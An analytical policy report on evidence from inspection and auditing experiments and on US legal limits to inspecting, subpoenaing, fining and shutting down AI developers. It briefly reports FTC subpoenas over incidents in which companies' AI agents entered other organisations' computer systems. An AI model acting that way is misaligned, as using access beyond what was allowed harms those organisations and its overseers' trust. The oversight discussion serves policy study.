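Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' logs, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous even as it gets safer.

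The same researchers later studied a federal programme that randomly selected workplaces from those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, describes the results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*.

| | California | Federal programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 409 inspected firms and 409 matched firms | 13,251 workplaces in a lottery, 2001 to 2010 |
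| What counted as an injury | A workers' compensation claim | An injury that kept someone off work |
| Change in injuries | 9.4% fewer | 3% fewer in workplaces that the lottery chose, 4% fewer in those actually inspected |
| Could it be chance? | Unlikely (significant at the 5% level) | Possibly (p = 0.07) |
| Harm to business | None detected | None detected |

The federal trial deserves more weight than the California study, although its result is less impressive, because its sample is far larger and a lottery decided which workplaces to inspect. In California, the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its names. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the California study rates its causal evidence only "moderate", although Levine (2012) told Congress that the study could be analysed like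 a clinical trial. The federal estimate may be slightly low, because 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway.

A federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries over four years, which comes to roughly $4,250 of public money per injury. For California, Levine estimated what employers and their insurers saved. The average firm's compensation claims cost $25,253 a year, and inspection cut the cost of claims by 26%, so over five years the direct saving was

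$$\$25{,}253 \times 0.26 \times 5 \approx \$32{,}800.$$

Levine's headline figure is much higher, $98,000 to $197,000, because it adds $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of claims. Those multiples come from an insurer's survey of business executives, so the figure for claims alone is more reliable.

The finding of "no detectable job loss" is also weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect on sales in California was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. The interval for employment is more reassuring, ranging from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise.

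*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and estimated that the risk of injury was 25% lower in inspected workplaces. The plausible range was wide, from 3% to 43% lower, and most of the newer studies were observational, so the federal lottery is a better guide to the size of the effect. None of the newer studies covered occupational diseases, which can take years to appear, so the evidence is mostly about common accidents that come to light quickly.

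### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

The most useful experiment for AI policy took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, may audit at most 15 plants a year, and can lose their certification for a false report. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years.

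In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent engineers remeasure pollutants at some of the plants that third-party auditors had checked. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the engineers' readings. Many auditors probably took no measurements, since plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

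The researchers then changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a fixed fee nearly twice what other plants paid.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

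False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was more likely to act on accurate reports about them. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with fewer than 10% for plants just above the limit.

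How plants respond to an inspection probably also depends on what it costs them to comply. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act, and by more in industries where cutting emissions is usually cheap. Their data are observational, but the pattern is what one would expect.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. A licensing system that screens auditors for competence and good character could easily miss this problem.

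Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not tell which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher pay and report no more accurately, and rechecks would achieve less if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. They estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

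Similar problems arise in richer countries. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies stood to lose more business.

### Letting inspectors choose

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat, this time with the state's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at some plants and requiring the extra visits to be random raised compliance only slightly.

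The regulator was already sending inspectors where it expected the worst pollution. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it thought dirtiest might get ten. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to ordinary plants and found fewer extreme offenders. Duflo and colleagues modeled the regulator's choices and estimated that visits chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate comes from a simulation fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little to reduce pollution.

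Random inspection seems to have worked better in the United States because the agencies chose at random only among workplaces they already considered dangerous. An AI regulator could do the same by identifying the riskiest projects and then choosing at random which of them to examine on a given day. This would make it harder for developers to prepare for a visit and for officials to spare a company they liked.

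The Gujarat regulator chose well which plants to inspect, even though it knew little about how much each one polluted. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further. For AI, incident reports and logs would provide that monitoring.

### Examiners who stay close to a company

When Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, he compared them to bank supervisors. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examines whether closer supervision makes American banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the examiners' time, even allowing for their size and risk, so a bank can get extra attention because its district has no bigger ones. The paper compares such banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The closely supervised banks made less risky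 loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

This is encouraging for Amodei's plan, but the banks weren't assigned to districts at random, and the study measured how much attention they got, not whether examiners became too friendly with them. The Gujarat experiment can't settle that question either, because its auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit and had little time to form loyalties. An embedded evaluator may share an office with a developer's staff for months. Some psychologists, cited by Duflo and colleagues, think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives made the Gujarat auditors much more truthful, which gives some reason to doubt that view, but the experiment didn't test long relationships.

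Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because auditors need time to learn a client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year where this takes a long time, as it surely does at a frontier laboratory. A fixed term of two or three years, which the developer could not shorten or renew, would be a reasonable compromise.

### A simulated market for AI evaluation

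Because there are no experiments on AI developers, some researchers have used simulations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers, an organisation that tests models, and a regulator. In some runs, language models play the developers' strategy teams and the regulator's staff, and make decisions once every simulated month. The regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, force disclosure, order an audit or impose a sanction.

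The simulation doesn't yet show whether ordered audits work. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and the developer had recovered to about 68% of the market by the end of the run. There was no matching run without the audit, so its effect is unknown. The paper lists audits of voluntary safety promises as a subject for later work. The results of that work would still depend partly on the model's assumption that an audit automatically imposes a minimum level of safety spending.

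Dave and colleagues made a small comparison to see what happens when the testing organisation earns money from developers. Developers could pay to take a test several times and keep the best score, and could buy early information about new tests. In both runs with language models, the gap between published scores and what customers got widened slightly. Two runs are too few to rely on, and the effect on market concentration went in the opposite direction when simple rules, rather than language models, made the decisions. Developers do test repeatedly in practice; Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, before releasing Llama 4.

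### What carries over to AI developers

The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor probably applies best to AI. The FRONTIER Act would let each very large developer hire its own licensed verifier, and OpenAI chose the assessors it now hosts. The pressure on these evaluators could be worse than in Gujarat, where an auditor who annoyed one plant owner could look for work at hundreds of other plants. If there are only five possible clients, losing one means losing a fifth of the market. An evaluator that takes no payment avoids part of the problem, but it may still want the developer to invite it back.

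Congress could copy most of the Gujarat reform. The Commerce Department would assign the verifiers, and developers would pay into a common fund. The assignments could not be entirely random, because the department would have to avoid assigning verifiers to developers they had ties to. The department might also need some examiners of its own.

Rechecking a verifier's work would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chimney about ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no such limit for checking a verifier's opinion that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Dave and colleagues point out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

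Still, much of what a verifier reports is factual, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known jailbreak, whether the logs are complete, and whether staff ran the tests that the company's safety framework requires. A second team could repeat a random sample of those checks on the same version of the model, and the government could pay more to verifiers whose findings the second team confirmed. Bonuses for broader judgements would be a mistake, because they would reward verifiers for guessing what the second team would say.

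Rare disasters create a different difficulty, since a regulator may never learn from accident figures whether its inspections work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have one serious accident per decade on average, and that inspection would halve the rate. The regulator would expect five accidents in ten years without inspections and two or three with them. If it then saw only two, it might declare success. But if accidents strike independently, the chance of two or fewer in a decade when inspection does nothing is

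$$e^{-5}\left(1 + 5 + \frac{5^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.12,$$

or about one in eight. After a decade, the evidence would still be weaker than the federal workplace trial's. The regulator would have to judge its inspections by more frequent events, such as how many faults inspectors find and how quickly developers fix them. Reported incidents would be a poor measure at first, because good inspectors would probably make companies notice and record more of them, as happened with injury logs.

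The reassuring findings about cost apply least well to AI developers. A workplace inspector can read a factory's injury records without putting the business at risk, but an examiner with access to model weights could leak a developer's most valuable asset. A developer also has more to lose from a mistaken order to stop than a textile plant has from an inspection. None of these studies measured losses of this kind. A regulator would therefore do well to start with records, staff interviews and tests on the developer's own machines, and ask for a copy of the weights only if those were not enough.

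## What US courts allow: searches, subpoenas and shutdown orders

Under the US Constitution, a regulator can demand a company's records fairly easily, but entering its premises is harder. Officials can sometimes shut down a dangerous business before a hearing, as long as one follows soon afterwards. Judges developed these rules in cases about junkyards, hotels, coal mines and spoiled poultry. Congress hasn't passed a law on inspecting or recalling AI models, so judges have not yet applied the rules to one.

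Officials would probably need a law from Congress before they could set up a licensing system. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance.

### Entering a laboratory

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical company refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant. A federal statute allowed the inspection, but the Supreme Court sided with the owner. The Court also made such warrants easy to get, because an inspector with no evidence that the company broke the law can instead show that the agency chose it under a general plan with neutral criteria. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company,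 so the visit can still be a surprise.

Some industries have less protection. In 1982 five police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant, checked the numbers on his vehicles and found stolen ones. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *New York v. Burger* (1987), upheld the search because vehicle dismantling was a "closely regulated" business, whose owners can expect less privacy. Even in such a business, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions:

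- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a Los Angeles law that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The majority held that owners must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face a penalty. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards.

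An AI developer would argue that it is more like a hotel. The majority in *Patel* reasoned that criminals can misuse almost any business, but that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous". It also did not count rules that apply to businesses generally, such as licences to operate in Los Angeles. The government would reply, citing a passage the Court quoted in *Burger*, that it would be absurd to exempt a new industry such as nuclear power from warrantless inspections merely because its regulation is recent.

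The government's case would be stronger if Congress first required frontier developers to hold licences. The Court has held that a gun dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that inspections come with it, and Open Casebook notes that several appeals courts have applied similar reasoning to companies regulated under food and drug law. Rules aimed at a few companies would also help. Illinois's SB 315, which the law firm Akerman calls deliberately narrow, covers only developers that train very large models and have over $500 million in revenue.

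Lower courts have been more permissive about inspections than *Patel* might suggest. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business. According to Midpage's summary, it also held that closely regulated businesses have no right to a review before they comply. If a massage business counts as closely regulated, a frontier AI laboratory might too.

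The Tenth Circuit (2024) was more cautious about a Kansas kennel that had to open its premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It told the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists some of the factors, including any history of inspections without a warrant, how extensive the rules are, whether other places have similar ones, and the potential threat. The government's case for treating frontier AI as closely regulated is strongest on the potential threat and weakest on the history of inspections.

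Suppose that inspectors arrived unannounced at Anthropic's offices under a new federal law, with no warrant. The outcome would depend largely on these facts:

| Fact | Would help the inspectors | Would help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Evidence that failures in laboratories can cause mass harm | Mostly speculative harm, or harm that depends on customers' misuse |
| Existing regulation | A licence and detailed duties specific to frontier developers | Little beyond the inspection clause itself |
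| Need for surprise | Staff could delete logs or end an experiment within minutes | Copies of the logs exist elsewhere, or officials could have got a warrant in time |
| Limits on officials | Fixed intervals or random selection, with a defined scope | Officials may come whenever they like and see anything |

An AI regulator would find it hard to prove that it needs surprise inspections. Los Angeles argued that hotel owners would falsify their registers if they had time, but the Court answered that an officer could guard a suspect register until a hearing, or get a warrant without telling the owner. The regulator would have a better argument than Los Angeles did, because logs spread across thousands of servers are much harder to guard than a book.

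Congress can more easily limit officials' discretion. The Court has approved a mining law that called for at least four inspections a year, but it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police search the same hotel ten times a day. A court recently rejected a scheme for inspecting cannabis businesses because it gave officers too much discretion, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*.

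Today, with no licensing system and little federal regulation specific to AI, a court would probably require a warrant for an inspection. Years of regulation or a serious accident could change that. But Congress has little reason to risk relying on the exception to the warrant requirement, because getting a warrant would take inspectors little time and remove the most obvious ground for a lawsuit. The main drawback is that an inspection warrant can't replace a criminal one. Inside Privacy reports that in May 2025, the federal court for the Southern District of Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace.

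Inspectors would also come across customers' private conversations. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, warned that governments were obtaining more data about individuals than ever from companies such as Uber and Airbnb in the name of regulation. An AI inspection law could let examiners see safety records and test results but require a separate order for chats linked to identifiable customers. Officials wouldn't need a warrant to test a model that anyone can use, since they could open an account.

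### Demanding documents

The standard for subpoenas is much more lenient. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could demand wage records from newspaper publishers without probable cause to believe they had broken the law. *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) went further, allowing an agency to investigate merely to assure itself that a company is complying with the law. Courts generally enforce a subpoena if the investigation is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant.

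Courts can be lenient because a company can object before it faces a penalty, a protection the Los Angeles hotels lacked. Administrative subpoena powers are also very common. The majority in *Patel* cited a 2002 Justice Department report that found about 335 of them across the federal government.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has used its powers on AI developers several times. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about how chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

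The latest demands concern safety more directly. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The subpoenas cover incidents in which the companies' AI agents entered other organisations' systems, as well as safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency also plans to subpoena third parties. Later that month the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives but did not confirm whether it had done the same at OpenAI, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*.

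The companies would struggle to have these subpoenas cancelled altogether. If a developer told customers its agents were safe and the agents then broke into other organisations' computers, its incident records are plainly relevant to whether it misled anyone. The developer could still argue that 50 pages of demands are too broad, or ask for its trade secrets to be protected. If it refused to comply, the FTC would have to ask a federal judge to enforce the subpoena.

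Existing law gives officials less power to examine a model. The FTC can demand existing files and written answers, but it is much less clear whether it could require a developer to let FTC staff run experiments on an unreleased model. Its authority also depends on unfair or deceptive business practices, so a dangerous experiment that affected nobody outside the laboratory might fall outside it. A new safety statute could fill both gaps.

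An FTC case can still end in a shutdown. Perez recounts a 2024 settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years and required it to delete models built from customers' images. The FTC could also use this authority for political ends. The Cato Institute reports that the agency intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models deceptive. Because the standard for subpoenas is lenient, the FTC could easily start such an investigation, even if it later lost the case.

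### Shutting down a model before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is necessary by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake, and the government's need to act quickly.

In an emergency, the government can act before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize poultry without a prior hearing when inspectors considered it rotten, since the owner could sue later if they were wrong. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer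 within five days.

An emergency order against a frontier model could probably pass this test. Millions of customers might lose a useful product, but most could switch to another. Meanwhile, a model that was helping someone attack a power grid could do great damage during a week of hearings. The government's case is weakest on the risk of error, because experts may disagree about what a jailbreak shows, whereas an inspector can see that a mine wall is about to collapse. Given that risk, the 30 days the FRONTIER Act allows for a decision after a hearing request seem long.

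The government may also have to tell a company why it acted. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, even though the case involved national security. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic gave no supporting facts, so a court following *Ralls* might well have found it inadequate if the department had provided nothing else.

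Due process protects a developer better after release than before it, because a company that already has a licence can lose it, while an applicant may only hope to get one. Mark and Scher think a licensing law would raise few due process problems, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Congress can also require more than the constitutional minimum. Under federal workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days if a lawsuit would be impracticable. Perez places both on a range of stopping powers. The Clean Air Act is probably the better model for AI, because it allows immediate action but requires the agency to go to court to extend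 the order.

A court can block a shutdown order that covers too much, even when the danger is real. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew it and issued another with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because the injunction covered only the first order.

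An order halting every model above a computing threshold would invite the same objection, unless officials could explain why they all posed the same danger. The drilling case also shows that a developer could defeat one shutdown order in court and receive another soon afterwards, while its customers moved elsewhere.

### Whether a shutdown takes property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The closest case may be *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more important work. The Supreme Court refused the owners compensation because the government had not taken over the mines or used them itself.

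A temporary shutdown of a hosted model looks similar, because the developer keeps its weights and can put the model back on sale later. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Court set out the usual test for regulatory takings, which considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A company that invests in technology it has called dangerous has good reason to expect safety regulation.

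The developer would have a stronger takings claim if officials used its model for their own purposes or exposed its secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing them can be a taking if the government had promised to keep them confidential. A law that required developers to hand over weights would therefore need strict rules on who could see them. Even if a court found a taking, it would usually order compensation, so the claim would seldom stop a shutdown.

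### Fines and juries

Fines raise a separate problem because the Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court reasoned that the defendant was entitled to a jury because the fines were meant to punish and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

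The Court allowed a different arrangement on 4 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The Federal Communications Commission had fined four mobile carriers over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T. The Court upheld the system 8–1 because a company doesn't have to pay such a fine until the government wins a new trial, where the company has a right to a jury and the jury doesn't have to defer to the agency's findings. Until then, the company owes no interest, and the agency can't hold the unpaid fine against it.

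If the Department of Homeland Security could collect the AI Kill Switch Act's fines of up to $20 million a day without a trial, a developer would cite *Jarkesy* to challenge them. The government could answer that the Court has let agencies decide cases about new statutory duties with no common-law equivalent, and that keeping a shutdown mechanism is such a duty. This argument would be weaker if the developer had lied to officials, because that resembles common-law fraud.

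Congress could avoid the argument by copying the communications law. It should write the jury right into the statute. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, says the Court relied partly on an explicit right of that kind. This approach would delay penalties, because a developer that defied an order for 30 days could face $600 million in fines but pay nothing until it lost at trial. The Justice Department would also usually decide whether to sue, so it could drop a case after a safety agency had found a violation, unless Congress let the agency bring its own lawsuits.

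The government could ask a judge to enforce the shutdown order immediately, because judges traditionally issue injunctions without a jury. Disputes over money could be argued later.

### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

The Cato Institute argues that the First Amendment protects many expressive ways people develop and use AI. A chatbot helps people write essays, make political arguments and find information, so a government that shuts it down also interferes with speech. Sanctions law also bars the president from using certain emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify, and Harvard Law Review considers that arguable.

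Mark and Scher, who both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms and the text that people produce with a model, but not the model's weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal court treated his source code as speech because other researchers could read it. People can't read weights in that way, although a developer could argue that it chose a model's tone and values much as an editor chooses articles.

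Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that it was, but accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. A user's claim may therefore prove stronger than a claim on behalf of the model.

Courts can uphold a safety rule even if the First Amendment applies to it. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct even if this incidentally limits expression, as long as the regulation serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app, which about 170 million Americans used, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted the government's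 concern about China collecting users' data. A rule that required a developer to protect its weights or keep its agents out of other companies' computers would have even less to do with the opinions people express than the TikTok law did.

Requiring approval before release is riskier, because courts are especially suspicious of officials who can block speech in advance. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing system for models if it has clear procedures. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

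The hardest cases would involve the content of a model's answers. The government could not defend a rule against giving users instructions for making a pathogen purely as a rule about conduct, because the rule depends on what the answer contains. It would have to show that the instructions create a serious danger and that the rule does not restrict ordinary biology teaching. A rule against "woke" answers would be far more vulnerable because it targets a point of view. A court would have much less reason to suspect censorship if a recall statute covered only defined physical, financial and cyber harms and explicitly barred regulators from considering the political views expressed in a model's answers.
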